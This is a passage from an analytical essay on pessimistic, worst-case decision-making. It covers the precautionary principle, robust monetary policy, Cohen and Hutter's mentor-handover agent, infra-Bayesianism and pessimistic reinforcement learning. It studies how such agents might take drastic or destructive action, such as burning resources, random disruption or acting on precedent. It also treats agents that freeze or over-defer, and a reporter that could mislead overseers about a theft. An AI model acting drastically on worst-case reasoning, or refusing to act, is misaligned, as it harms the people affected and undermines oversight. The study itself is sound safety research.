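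Defenders also have to decide how much evidence makes a threat credible. Turner and Hartzell point out that Manson's objection targeted the weakest possible knowledge condition, but that too strong a condition causes a different problem. People proposed the principle for cases in which scientists can't yet tell whether an activity is harmful, and it no longer applies to those cases if it requires too much evidence. Daniel Steel defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, but acknowledges that earlier writers hadn't adequately answered the objection that it is either vacuous or irrational, depending on the interpretation. Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes is one attempt to avoid both problems.

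## The view that only credible hypotheses should count

Many people who find maximin attractive want to restrict its hypothesis set to credible possibilities. This might stop an agent from acting on far-fetched stories, but the agent could still act drastically, because drastic action is the safest option under some credible hypotheses.

### Realistic outcomes

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from Rawls and added a fourth, that the outcomes considered be realistic. Without it, a purely theoretical catastrophe could still decide the choice. The hardest of Rawls's three conditions to meet is probably that people care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.

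The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which plain maximin seems far too cautious. One option is worth 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first because its worst case is one point better. Gardiner's principle would apply only if 6 were tolerable, 5 were unacceptable, and the people choosing hardly cared about the difference between 7 and 15. The growers' council wouldn't meet his conditions either, because although releasing the wasp guarantees 10 over its first three hypotheses, growers surely care whether they get 10 or 50.

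Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, accepts that Gardiner's principle avoids paralysis, because it requires comparing options instead of judging each one alone. He objects that it covers few of the cases in which people appeal to precaution. His example is genetically modified crops, which supporters say could give everyone a secure supply of food. Opponents argue that the crops probably won't provide it, that other methods could, and that the risks are greater than supporters admit, not that food security matters little. Gardiner had interpreted these arguments as a dispute about whether people should care about the potential gains. Clarke finds this interpretation highly implausible.

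Gardiner's interpretation seems better than Clarke allows. If other methods would provide the same food security, the crops add little to the guaranteed minimum, so opponents can disregard that gain and still care a great deal about food. But people then have to judge how likely the crops are to succeed in order to tell whether the condition holds, and Gardiner meant the principle for cases in which they can't judge this reliably. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges the principle even in the central environmental cases, arguing that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better.

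The requirement of realism is less controversial, at least in the abstract. According to the philosopher Hopster, everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. It is harder to say which threats are realistic, and Clarke reports that Gardiner admitted to making little progress on this. The philosopher David Resnik, who proposed his own principle as an alternative to maximin, requires scientific arguments for a threat, such as a precedent or an analogy with a known danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a threat can be plausible in this sense even if people consider it almost impossible. That would be a problem for maximin, which ignores how likely a hypothesis is once it is in the set.

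A realistic threat can also call for a very large intervention. Gardiner thinks his principle fits climate change well, where the precaution is to change how whole economies produce energy. Clarke recounts Manson's suggestion that large cuts in American emissions might lead to a global depression, chaos and eventually a dictatorship. Excluding that chain of events as unrealistic while keeping the climate disaster strengthens the case for intervening. People who keep disasters on both sides have to decide which is worse, and Clarke notes that they may have no rational way to compare, say, extreme warming with extreme famine.

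### Models that the data can't rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who did much to bring robust control into economics, test credibility more exactly. They start from a reference model, the one a policymaker with no doubts would use, and ask how easily the available data could distinguish it from a rival model.

Suppose a statistician knows that one of the two models produced the data, considers them equally likely, and picks the one that gives the data the higher probability. The *detection-error probability* is the chance of picking the wrong one:

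$$p=\tfrac12\Pr(\text{picks rival}\mid\text{reference true})+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{picks reference}\mid\text{rival true})$$

$p$ is one half if the models make identical predictions and close to zero if the data clearly separate them. To choose the size of the hypothesis set, economists find the worst model in a small set, simulate data from it and from the reference model, and estimate $p$. They then enlarge the set, which makes its worst model easier to detect, until $p$ falls to a chosen level, often 10 or 20 per cent.

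A simple case shows how the limit depends on the amount of data. Under the reference model, quarterly shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. Under the rival, they average $\delta$ points. With $n$ independent quarters of data,

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the cutoff is 10 per cent and the bank has 100 quarters of data, it has to guard against a permanent bias of up to 0.26 points. With 400 quarters, the limit falls to 0.13.

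The test is much weaker against rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster each quarter is one in 1,000 under the rival model and zero under the reference model. Even if the rival is true, 100 quarters will probably pass without a disaster, so the statistician will usually pick the reference model. Here $p$ is about 45 per cent, well above the cutoff. A 10 per cent cutoff would admit any rival model of this kind with a disaster chance of up to 1.6 per cent a quarter.

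If the disaster follows only from an action that nobody has ever taken, past data can't count against it, and $p$ is exactly one half. The same is true if the disaster follows from inaction, but only starting next year. Hansen and Sargent seldom face such cases because they usually consider rivals that distort the shocks in the reference model, but the test wouldn't exclude such disasters.

### Sets estimated from past errors

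Onatski and Williams objected to limiting only the size of the disturbances because the resulting rule could make the economy unstable if the model's coefficients were slightly wrong. In a 2003 revision of their paper, they instead estimated how the model tended to go wrong. They allowed its errors to depend on past inflation, output and interest rates, allowed shocks to persist, and included the mistakes in early economic data that statisticians later correct. They then drew thousands of possible versions of the errors in proportion to their posterior probability. For the maximin bank, they built a set that covered half of these draws for each source of error at each speed of fluctuation.

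Onatski and Williams started from very loose prior beliefs, which made the set of models too large to be useful. For every simple rule they tried, the set contained a model that made the economy unstable. Every rule therefore had the same disastrous worst case, and maximin couldn't choose among them. They then tightened the priors so that the economy would be stable under Taylor's rule in about 90 per cent of the cases drawn from them.

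The table gives the best coefficients on inflation and the output gap. The averaging bank minimises expected loss. The last column covers only errors in fluctuations lasting 6 to 32 quarters.

| Errors the bank allows for | Averaging bank | Maximin bank | Maximin bank, 6 to 32 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10, 1.20 | 2.10, 1.20 | 2.10, 1.20 |
| Coefficients and time lags, loose priors | 1.44, 0.55 | No rule guarantees stability | No rule guarantees stability |
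| Persistence of shocks, loose priors | 2.14, 1.36 | 2.09, 1.35 | 1.98, 1.18 |
| Mistakes in early data, loose priors | 3.12, 1.26 | 2.32, 1.02 | 2.14, 0.76 |
| All of these, tighter priors | 2.73, 1.18 | 2.00, 1.00 | 1.50, 0.50 |

When all the errors are combined under the tighter priors, the maximin bank responds almost exactly as it would if it trusted the model. If it considers only the medium-length fluctuations, it follows Taylor's rule. Both responses are much milder than the coefficient of 6.42 on inflation that Onatski and Stock found when they limited the average square of the disturbance. Choosing the hypothesis set more carefully can therefore eliminate some very aggressive recommendations.

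But stricter standards of credibility don't always make policy milder. With all the errors and loose priors, the averaging bank's coefficients were 1.52 and 0.25. Tightening the priors raised them to 2.73 and 1.18, because it removed many of the models in which a strong response made the economy unstable. (Onatski and Williams had to cap this bank's losses, because otherwise any chance of instability would have made every rule infinitely bad.)

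The set for the maximin bank also included combinations of errors that the data made unlikely, even though each error could look credible on its own. Onatski and Williams set the limits separately for each source of error and each speed of fluctuation, ignoring how the errors were related. As a result, the worst model in the set performed far worse than the middle half of the models drawn from the posterior distribution.

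### What happens at a cutoff

An agent with credences can use them to limit its set, as Cohen and Hutter's does by keeping only the most credible hypotheses. But with such a cutoff, a slight increase in a hypothesis's credence may take it from having no effect on the agent's choices to determining them completely.

Suppose an engineer can either leave a reservoir full, which is the default, or drain it, which would deprive the valley of water for a year. The figures in this example are invented.

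| Hypothesis | Credence | Leave it full | Drain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound dam | 0.800 | 100 | 60 |
| Slow leak | 0.162 | 80 | 60 |
| Weak wall | 0.030 | −400 | 55 |
| Unstable banks | 0.008 | 100 | −1,000 |

A 95 per cent set contains only the first two hypotheses, which together have a probability of 96.2 per cent. The worst case is 80 for leaving the reservoir full and 60 for draining it, so a maximin engineer leaves it full. A 99 per cent set also includes the weak wall. The worst case is then −400 for leaving the reservoir full and 55 for draining it, so the engineer drains it. A 99.9 per cent set also includes the unstable banks, which lower the worst case for draining to −1,000, so the engineer leaves the reservoir full again.

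An averaging engineer would leave the reservoir full, with an expected value of 81.8 compared with 51.4 for draining it, and would drain it only if the credence in the weak wall rose above about 9 per cent. With the 95 per cent set, the maximin engineer switches to draining at about 4.2 per cent, because the weak wall has no influence on the choice just below that point but determines the worst case just above it. A minor inspection report could therefore lead the maximin engineer to drain the reservoir even though leaving it full would still have an expected value about 24 points higher.

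The result can also depend on how finely the engineer divides the hypotheses. A 96.5 per cent set includes the weak wall, so the engineer drains the reservoir. Now suppose the engineer replaces that hypothesis with ten, each placing the weakness in a different section of the wall and each with a credence of 0.3 per cent, so that the total probability of a weak wall stays the same. The unstable banks are now the next most credible hypothesis, and including them brings the total to 97 per cent. The set therefore leaves out all ten weak-wall hypotheses, and the engineer leaves the reservoir full.

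A cutoff answers Harsanyi's complaint that a possibility can decide everything no matter how unlikely it is. But it treats the dangers of acting and of not acting the same way, so raising it doesn't always make the agent more cautious. Cohen and Hutter's agent becomes more cautious as its cutoff rises only because it also has a reward floor and a mentor.

### Making strange hypotheses too complex

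In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes limiting the adversary to simple world-models. If designers can make the unwanted models more complex, they can make the agent less pessimistic and still get the protection they need.

Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its credence, as in theoretical agents that favour short programs. This penalty works well against arbitrary hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis might predict disaster unless the agent makes one exact series of 30 yes-or-no choices. If the series has no simple pattern, specifying it takes about 30 bits, which reduces the hypothesis's credence by a factor of about a billion.

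Many drastic hypotheses are short. "Disaster follows if anyone opens the valve" and "disaster follows unless someone opens the valve" are about equally simple, so a limit on complexity can't exclude one and keep the other.

As in the Golden Handcuffs design, complexity can favour restraint when the default is a long-established routine. If the valve has stayed shut for a million steps without harm, a hypothesis on which keeping it shut becomes disastrous must specify the step when that happens, which may take up to about 20 bits. A hypothesis on which opening the valve is disastrous doesn't have to specify a step. This advantage disappears if something unusual makes the step easy to describe, such as the river passing its record height.

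Cohen also suggested limiting pessimism to selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying. He applies a similar idea to a well-known problem in AI safety. An AI system guards a diamond, and people train a *reporter* on videos they have labelled to tell them whether the diamond is still there. But two very different reporters may fit those labels. One answers from the information the system has. The other reports what a person watching the video would believe, so it would miss a theft clever enough to fool that person. Cohen proposes using several reporters that fit the data and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. This works as long as at least one of them answers from the system's information.

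What an agent is pessimistic about therefore affects whether pessimism leads to restraint. Pessimism about whether it is lying gives it a reason to stay silent, while pessimism about whether the diamond is gone gives it a reason to raise the alarm. The consequences of raising the alarm depend on whether that brings a guard or triggers something more drastic. Designers could apply pessimism only to harm from the agent's own actions, which would exclude from the worst case any hypotheses in which inaction leads to catastrophe. But the agent would still include those hypotheses when averaging, so a sufficiently likely or severe disaster could lead it to intervene.

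### Averaging over sets of hypotheses

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, doesn't require a sharp line between credible and incredible hypotheses. It starts from the idea that the world may be too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly right. Kosoy told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that such an agent dogmatically believes the world is simple enough for it to model.

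An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, if the agent observes an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one hypothesis might be that every second digit is zero, with no assumption about the others. The set of all probability distributions that fit this description represents the hypothesis. If the agent averaged over that set, it would get definite predictions about digits it knows nothing about.

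The agent has a credence $w_i$ in each hypothesis $i$, and each hypothesis is a convex set $H_i$ of distributions. In simple cases, the value of an option is

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\min_{h\in H_i}EU_h(a)$$

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages over the hypotheses. This reduces to ordinary expected utility if each set contains just one distribution, and to ordinary maximin if there is only one hypothesis. Kosoy pointed out that the agent can also combine the sets into one convex set, which contains every average formed by taking one distribution from each set and weighting them by $w_i$. It is then a maximin agent over the combined set, but every distribution in that set reflects the agent's credences.

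Suppose an agent is playing a game worth 0.6, or nothing if a meteor kills everyone. It could instead say goodbye to its friends, which is worth 0.1 whether or not the meteor comes. The agent gives 5 per cent credence to the hypothesis that anything might happen, including the meteor. Plain maximin recommends the goodbyes, because their worst case is 0.1 and the game's is zero. The infra-Bayesian agent values the game at $0.95\times0.6=0.57$, so it keeps playing. It would stop only if its credence in that hypothesis exceeded about 83 per cent.

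The meteor can still influence small choices. A quick phone call might slightly reduce the value of the game but be worth something if there is a meteor. The agent makes the call if that benefit is more than 19 times the loss in the game. If every action has the same worst case under the meteor hypothesis, that hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, and the agent acts on the hypotheses under which its actions do make a difference.

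This also removes the abrupt change at a cutoff. An infra-Bayesian engineer who treats the four hypotheses about the reservoir separately leaves it full, as the averaging engineer does. But if the engineer doesn't know how much damage a weak wall would cause, they evaluate that hypothesis by the largest loss they consider possible. If that loss is more than about 1,400, the engineer drains the reservoir, even with a credence of only 3 per cent in the weak wall.

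Designers also have to decide which uncertainties get credences and which belong inside a hypothesis. If the engineer puts the sound dam, the slow leak and the weak wall into a single hypothesis of "unknown strength", with a credence of 0.992, maximin applies to all three. Leaving the reservoir full is then worth −396 and draining it is worth 47, so merging the hypotheses reverses the choice without adding any new possibility.

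### Learning which hypotheses to take seriously

Maximin raises a further problem when an agent learns. Kosoy explained that an agent can abandon a plan it had good reason to make if it uses the obvious method, which is to update every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule and then take the worst case again. The plan may accept a bad result in one situation to avoid a worse one in another, but after the update the agent ignores the situation that didn't occur.

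She and Appel therefore record how likely each distribution made the evidence, and the value the agent would have received if the evidence had been different. In an illustrative case, a hypothesis contains two distributions, A and B, and the agent has just seen evidence that had a probability of 50 per cent under A but only 1 per cent under B. A bold action is now worth 0.9 under A and nothing under B, while a cautious one is worth 0.3 under both. If the agent only updates both distributions, it chooses the cautious action, because B still counts fully.

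Suppose that other evidence would have led to a value of 0.8 under either distribution. With the fuller record, the bold action scores $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8=0.85$ under A and $0.01\times0+0.99\times0.8=0.79$ under B. The cautious action scores 0.55 and 0.80. The agent therefore chooses the bold action, whose worst score is higher. The evidence was so unlikely under B that the agent's action now hardly affects its score there. But B, though discredited, would still make the agent choose the cautious action if the other evidence would have led to a value of only 0.1.

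The agent also updates its credences in whole hypotheses. One hypothesis might put an upper limit on the chance that the agent will break down in the next minute. If the world stays within that limit, the agent can learn to rely on it and doesn't have to act as if a breakdown were imminent.

### An imagined adversary

Infra-Bayesians often describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary called Murphy, who picks the worst distribution that a hypothesis allows. Readers of Kosoy and Appel's work have asked what stops Murphy from threatening the agent with disaster no matter what it does, or with disaster unless it performs one arbitrary series of actions.

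The general threat doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it lowers the value of every action equally, but the specific one can. If all the agent's hypotheses were of the form "you lose unless you take this exact sequence of actions", the agent would obey the one with the highest credence. Infra-Bayesians have conceded this, adding that AIXI, which has no Murphy, would do the same. Including more mundane hypotheses limits the problem. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and obeying a threat would lower it by 0.01 if the world is normal. The agent then obeys only if its credence in the threat exceeds about 1 per cent. But if obeying wouldn't lower utility in a normal world, even a tiny credence is enough.

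One reader worried that a worst-case agent would destroy resources. If Murphy needs energy to cause harm, the agent might burn all the energy it can find to leave less for Murphy. Another reader suggested that an agent that didn't understand a new particle might blow up the physics laboratory, in case the results had turned a badly secured computer into a hostile superintelligence.

The reply was that Murphy is only a way to picture the minimum, not a being in the world, and that the agent also has credences in less hostile hypotheses. Suppose acting normally is worth 1 if the world is ordinary and 0 if available energy makes disaster possible, while burning the energy is worth 0.3 either way. An agent that uses plain maximin burns it, so the worry is justified for that agent. An infra-Bayesian agent burns it only if its credence in the hostile hypothesis exceeds 70 per cent. Even then, it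 might do better to wait for signs of trouble before burning anything.

That reassurance depends on the range of utility as well as the credences. If acting normally under the hostile hypothesis has a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, and the other utilities stay the same, the agent burns the energy once its credence in that hypothesis exceeds about one in 1,400.

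## Is doing nothing safe under every hypothesis?

Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids untried actions because its world-models include a disaster after each one. The world-models also include disasters that strike if nobody tries an action in time. Neither Cohen and Hutter's paper nor Ebtekar and Cohen's discusses this second kind of disaster, so the results below are inferences from the published proofs.

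### A disaster with a deadline

Suppose nobody has ever opened the greenhouse valve, and opening it would make no difference in the true world $\mu$. One of the agent's world-models, the *opening copy*, is a catastrophe-from-action hypothesis. It matches $\mu$ until someone opens the valve and gives zero reward from then on. Another, the *deadline copy*, is a catastrophe-from-inaction hypothesis. It matches $\mu$ except that, if nobody has opened the valve by step $T$, it gives zero reward from then on.

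The agent has the same reason to include both. "Step $T$ has come and the valve is still shut" is an event in Cohen and Hutter's sense, and a computer can check it easily. The deadline copy is the copy their proof constructs for this event.

Until step $T$, the deadline copy predicts exactly what $\mu$ does, so no observation before then can change its credence relative to $\mu$. Neither ten thousand uneventful steps with the valve shut nor an inspection of the pipes would make a difference. The agent can refute the deadline copy only by letting step $T$ pass with the valve shut, just as it can refute the opening copy only by opening the valve.

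If the date passes harmlessly, copies with later deadlines remain, each with the same credence relative to $\mu$ as before. But Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, there are only finitely many times when the agent finds that every policy has a worst case of zero.

### What the agent does as the deadline approaches

At step $T$, every action either opens the valve or leaves it shut. The table gives the values first with a reward floor of zero and then with no shared floor.

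| Hypothesis | Leave shut, floor of 0 | Open, floor of 0 | Leave shut, no shared floor | Open, no shared floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True world | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Opening copy | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −10 |
| Deadline copy | 0 | 0.6 | −100 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | −100 | −10 |

With the floor, both options have a worst case of zero, so maximin doesn't favour either, and the handover rule passes the choice to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's theorem leads to the same result, because it implies that the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause either event, and one of them has to happen at step $T$. If the theorem limits each probability to 1 per cent, the agent has at most a 2 per cent chance of making this choice itself.

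Before the deadline, waiting still earns reward. Suppose the reward is 0.6 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. With $k$ steps left, waiting is worth $0.6(1-0.99^k)$ under the deadline copy, which is 0.38 with 100 steps left and 0.06 with ten. Opening the valve immediately is worth zero under the opening copy, so the agent leaves the valve shut.

As the worst-case value of waiting falls, the agent becomes more likely to hand over to the mentor at random. If the mentor would earn 0.6 in any world-model the agent draws, and the random amount is again between 0 and 2, the chance of a handover is 11 per cent with 100 steps left and 27 per cent with ten. Over those last 100 steps, the agent hands over about 19 times on average. The mentor therefore gets several chances to act before the deadline, but each lasts one step, and the design includes no way to tell the mentor which hypothesis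 prompted the handover.

The agent may never reach this point if it is less pessimistic. If its initial credences favour short descriptions, the deadline copy can be about a million times less credible than the opening copy, because its description has to specify an arbitrary date among a million steps. For some values of $\beta$, the set may therefore include only the opening copy, and the agent leaves the valve shut without asking anyone. But if the initial credences favoured the deadline copy, an agent with only that copy in its set would open the valve, because waiting would have a worst case of zero.

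In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that initial credences can determine how AIXI acts. AIXI averages over its world-models instead of using maximin. For any computable policy, they built a *dogmatic prior*, which strongly favours world-models that behave normally while the agent follows the policy and give zero reward for ever if it deviates. Following the policy never produces evidence against these world-models. AIXI would comply whether the policy was to leave the valve alone or to open it every morning.

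If the agent assigns the punishment a probability of 99.9 per cent, deviating is worth at most 0.001. It therefore deviates only if it expects even less from following the policy, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that it has little to lose in that case. Cohen and Hutter's agent is in a similar position at the deadline, except that a mentor takes over.

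The tie also depends on restricting the agent to deterministic policies, as Cohen and Hutter do. If the agent could open the valve with a probability of one half, it would escape disaster half the time under either copy. Its worst case would then be 0.3, so the rule for worst cases of zero wouldn't apply. It would still hand over at random 15 per cent of the time, but otherwise it would open the valve half the time. An agent that can hedge, as the growers' council did on the islands, might therefore cause the unprecedented event itself.

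### What the reward floor contributes

Without a shared floor, a maximin agent opens the valve, because its worst case is −10 if it opens the valve and −100 if it doesn't. If the two figures were swapped, it would leave the valve shut. The hypotheses have the same form as before and the agent is just as pessimistic, so the restraint in Cohen and Hutter's design depends on the floor and the mentor as well as on pessimism.

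A drawback of a floor is that it treats every disaster at or below it as equally bad. If doing nothing would be ten times worse than trying and failing to prevent a disaster, that is a good reason to try. An agent with a floor ignores this difference and leaves the mentor to weigh it.

A trained system would also rarely estimate both worst cases at exactly zero, so small errors would usually break the tie. If it estimated 0.003 for opening the valve and 0.001 for waiting, maximin would open the valve because of a difference of 0.002. A design that hands over below some small positive value would be safer than one that hands over only at zero.

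Golden Handcuffs already has a threshold of this kind, at −1, and it applies regardless of how the options compare below it. If $L$ is large enough to cover both opening the valve and missing the deadline, the agent's own policy can't be the first to do either, so the mentor must choose at step $T$. If $L$ covers only opening the valve, the agent may let the deadline pass, but it still won't be the first to open the valve, however many hypotheses it considers in which inaction causes a catastrophe. To guarantee a handover at an arbitrary deadline among a million steps, $L$ may have to be about a million times larger than for opening the valve, because the description of missing the deadline must also specify the date.

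### Drastic acts that have a precedent

Both safety results concern only events that have never happened, so a single precedent from the mentor can make forceful action possible again. If the mentor opens the valve once and nothing goes wrong, the opening copy is refuted, and only the agent's other hypotheses limit the value of opening the valve. Suppose the lowest value they assign to opening it is 0.2, and a new hypothesis predicts zero reward unless someone opens the valve again by a certain date. The agent then opens it when that date comes.

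That may be harmless in a greenhouse. But people have also drained reservoirs, cut off power to whole districts and slaughtered herds to stop a disease. An agent that has seen its mentor do these things may do them itself, even in different circumstances.

Greater pessimism reduces this risk because the agent draws finer distinctions. "Someone has opened the valve for the second time" and "someone has opened the valve during a frost" are events too, and each has its own copy with a disastrous ending. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent won't treat one opening as permission for a second, or draining one reservoir as permission to drain ten. But no $\beta$ below 1 covers every such distinction, and designers can't know in advance which will matter.

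### Emergencies

The opposite worry is that such an agent would do nothing even in a real emergency. Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and the only way to save the town is to open a gate that nobody has ever used. The agent won't open the gate, although doing nothing would be disastrous.

The mentor can open it. In both designs, an emergency can itself trigger the handover to the mentor. Once the river passes its record height, anything the agent does next will be the first action taken with the river that high. If that condition is simple enough for the agent's level of pessimism, every action looks disastrous to the agent and the mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. They expect this trigger to be more robust than a shutdown button because it is internal, and nobody outside has to notice the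 emergency first.

How long the mentor stays in charge depends on $L$. Suppose the event is "the river is above its old record", which recurs at every step of the flood. If $L$ is a million times the threshold for this event, the formula in the proof implies that the mentor makes at least the first 6,000 decisions. A levee that weakens slowly while every gauge reads normal might not trigger a handover, because no simple condition marks when the danger begins.

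A commenter in an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism suggested that random disruption can also be useful in a very bad world. On a quiz with five choices per question, someone whose method scores below 20 per cent would do better by guessing at random. Similarly, if under some hypothesis the present state of the world is worse than the likely result of breaking things at random, a worst-case agent may prefer to break things.

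Suppose carrying on is worth 100 in an ordinary world and −20 in a terrible one, while random disruption is worth 5 in either. Plain maximin chooses disruption. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats the two worlds as separate hypotheses chooses it only if its credence in the terrible world is above 79 per cent.

But the comparison with the quiz is partly misleading, because random guessing guarantees an expected score of 20 per cent whatever the correct answers are, while breaking machinery at random has no guaranteed minimum. If the agent adds a hypothesis in which disruption causes an explosion worth −50, a maximin agent carries on as before. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, disruption on an unprecedented scale would score zero.

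### When the mentor is slow, absent or wrong

In both formal designs, the mentor chooses an action immediately and without penalty. The world-models predict observations and rewards from the history of actions, which doesn't record who chose each one, so no hypothesis can make handing over to the mentor dangerous in itself. In a car at motorway speed, though, even a few seconds' delay in handing over is dangerous.

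If designers represented handing control to the mentor as an action with its own effects, the agent's world-models would include one in which disaster follows the first handover, and the mentor would score zero along with every other option. The published designs avoid this by exempting the mentor from the worst-case test. They assume that the mentor is safe rather than deriving its safety from pessimism.

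Driverless taxis in San Francisco had trouble relying on human confirmation in December 2025, when an outage cut power to nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. A surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion in some places. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution", and afterwards began giving its cars more information about outages to help them proceed more decisively.

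Waymo doesn't describe its cars as maximin agents, so the outage isn't a test of the formal designs. It does show why an average rate of requests can be a poor guide to how many people a fallback needs. An event that is new to one agent is often new to all of them, so they may all ask for help at once. Suppose ten operators can each answer one request a minute, which is plenty on a normal day. If an outage brings 20 requests a minute, then after half an hour 300 are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach an operator.

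The mentor may also be unreachable. The outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned of the danger of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

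Golden Handcuffs would need a mentor for far more than emergencies. Under Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99, each period of random mentor control lasts about 230 steps at step one million, and the agent runs for about 100 steps between periods. The mentor is therefore in charge about 70 per cent of the time at that point, and still about 26 per cent of the time at step one billion.

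An agent that finds no safe action may do nothing instead. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a design like this for agents that rely on stored memories. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and acts only if it can certify an action as safe under all of them. If it can't, it looks for a useful way to gather information, such as a check that might rule out some hypotheses. If it finds none, it defers, escalates or abstains. If it runs out of budget, it returns a "conservative fallback".

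With both the opening copy and the deadline copy in the set, neither choice about the valve could receive a certificate, and no check before the deadline could distinguish the copies from the true world. *SafeCommit*'s algorithm doesn't require a certificate for abstaining, so the agent could let the deadline pass even though one of its hypotheses predicts disaster. Escalating would at least give someone else the chance to open the valve.

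The mentor might also make the wrong choice. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen answered a critic who thought the 2020 agent was safe only if the mentor knew what was safe. He replied that the mentor only needs to act safely. If the mentor killed everyone, the combined system would too, but he didn't think that counted against the proposal. He also cited a corollary in the paper that, with high probability, the agent can't benefit from causing an unprecedented event, as judged by its own pessimistic estimate.

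People can act safely without knowing what is safe when the danger arises from leaving a routine. A cook who has never mixed bleach with acid acts safely without knowing what the mixture does. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about designs in which a person watches an agent and intervenes, because the person may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves. But if the deadline copy is true, following the routine leads to disaster, so the mentor has to know about the danger or open the valve by luck.

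According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), deferring to a supervisor is always optimal if the agent is uncertain and the supervisor is fully rational. If the supervisor can't distinguish options whose values are close, deferring is optimal only under further conditions. Under Cohen and Hutter's zero rule, however, an agent whose options all have a worst case of zero hands control to its mentor even if it has learned that the mentor is unreliable.

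### Whether a safe default exists

Pessimism can make agents conservative in some domains and favour neither caution nor aggression in others. If some default guarantees a tolerable result under every hypothesis the agent might add, a maximin agent never chooses an option whose worst case is worse than the default's. If every default fails under some hypothesis in the set, whether the agent holds back depends on how bad that failure is compared with the worst outcomes of the other options, or on whether someone else takes over.

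An agent that considers every computable world can't have a default that is safe in all of them. For any routine, one of those worlds makes continuing it disastrous from tomorrow. A safe default requires enough knowledge of the particular domain to rule those worlds out. For example, a lift has brakes that grip the rails if the cable fails, and engineers understand them well enough to trust that a stopped lift will stay where it is. An aircraft in flight has no comparable default, because stopping its engines doesn't keep it where it is.

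Designers must also check how long the guarantee lasts and whether it still holds when many agents use the same default. A taxi may be safe stopping at a dark junction for a minute while it waits for an answer, but hundreds doing so during an emergency can block the streets. As the outage continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

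## What pessimistic learning systems have done in tests

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested agents that learn from experience and optimise for the worst case. Pessimism usually made these agents more restrained, and sometimes so restrained that they achieved nothing. But most of them had an option that was safe under every hypothesis they considered, so we can learn little from the tests about an agent whose default might lead to disaster.

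### Agents that never forget a bad result

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rule that Heger introduced in 1994, $\hat Q$-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, $\hat Q(s,a)$, of the total reward it can count on after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. When it takes the action, receives reward $r$ and ends up in situation $s'$, it revises the estimate:

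$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\{\hat Q(s,a),\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\}$$

The estimate can fall but never rise. In effect, each result the agent sees after taking an action is added to the hypothesis set and stays there. Suppose an action earns 10 points except once in 10,000 tries, when it loses 100. After the first loss, the agent permanently values the action at −100, although it averages about 9.99 points.

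Sometimes this is a good trade. In an example from Heger, one policy earns 311 points on average but might earn only 44, while another always earns 310. (Both also earn the same small reward later.) The rule selects the second policy, which earns one point less on average but 266 more in the worst case.

In 2003 Gaskett tested Heger's rule in a simulated world with a cliff, where the agent's moves had partly random results. García and Fernández report that the agent never reached its goal, and that Gaskett found such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good. If the agent could slip on any route, the worst case on every route is a fall, so a careful route scores little better than a careless one. An agent following Heger's rule also has no mentor to show it that a route is safe enough.

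Gaskett proposed a compromise, which values an action at

$$r+\gamma\left[(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

As Cohen and Hutter explain, this assumes that at each later step the agent will take the worst available action with probability $\beta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the share of credence in Cohen and Hutter's own design. With $\beta$ at 0.5, Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it did sometimes reach the goal.

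An invented example shows why $\beta=0.5$ is already so pessimistic. A path runs along a cliff for three squares. Reaching the goal at the end is worth 100, stepping off is worth −100, and giving up is worth 0. There is no discounting, and every move works as intended. Walking on is worth 100 from the last square, $0.5\times100+0.5\times(-100)=0$ from the middle square, and $0.5\times0+0.5\times(-100)=-50$ from the first. The agent therefore gives up at the first square, although it would never step off. If $\beta$ is 0.25, walking on from the first square is worth 12.5, so the agent sets out.

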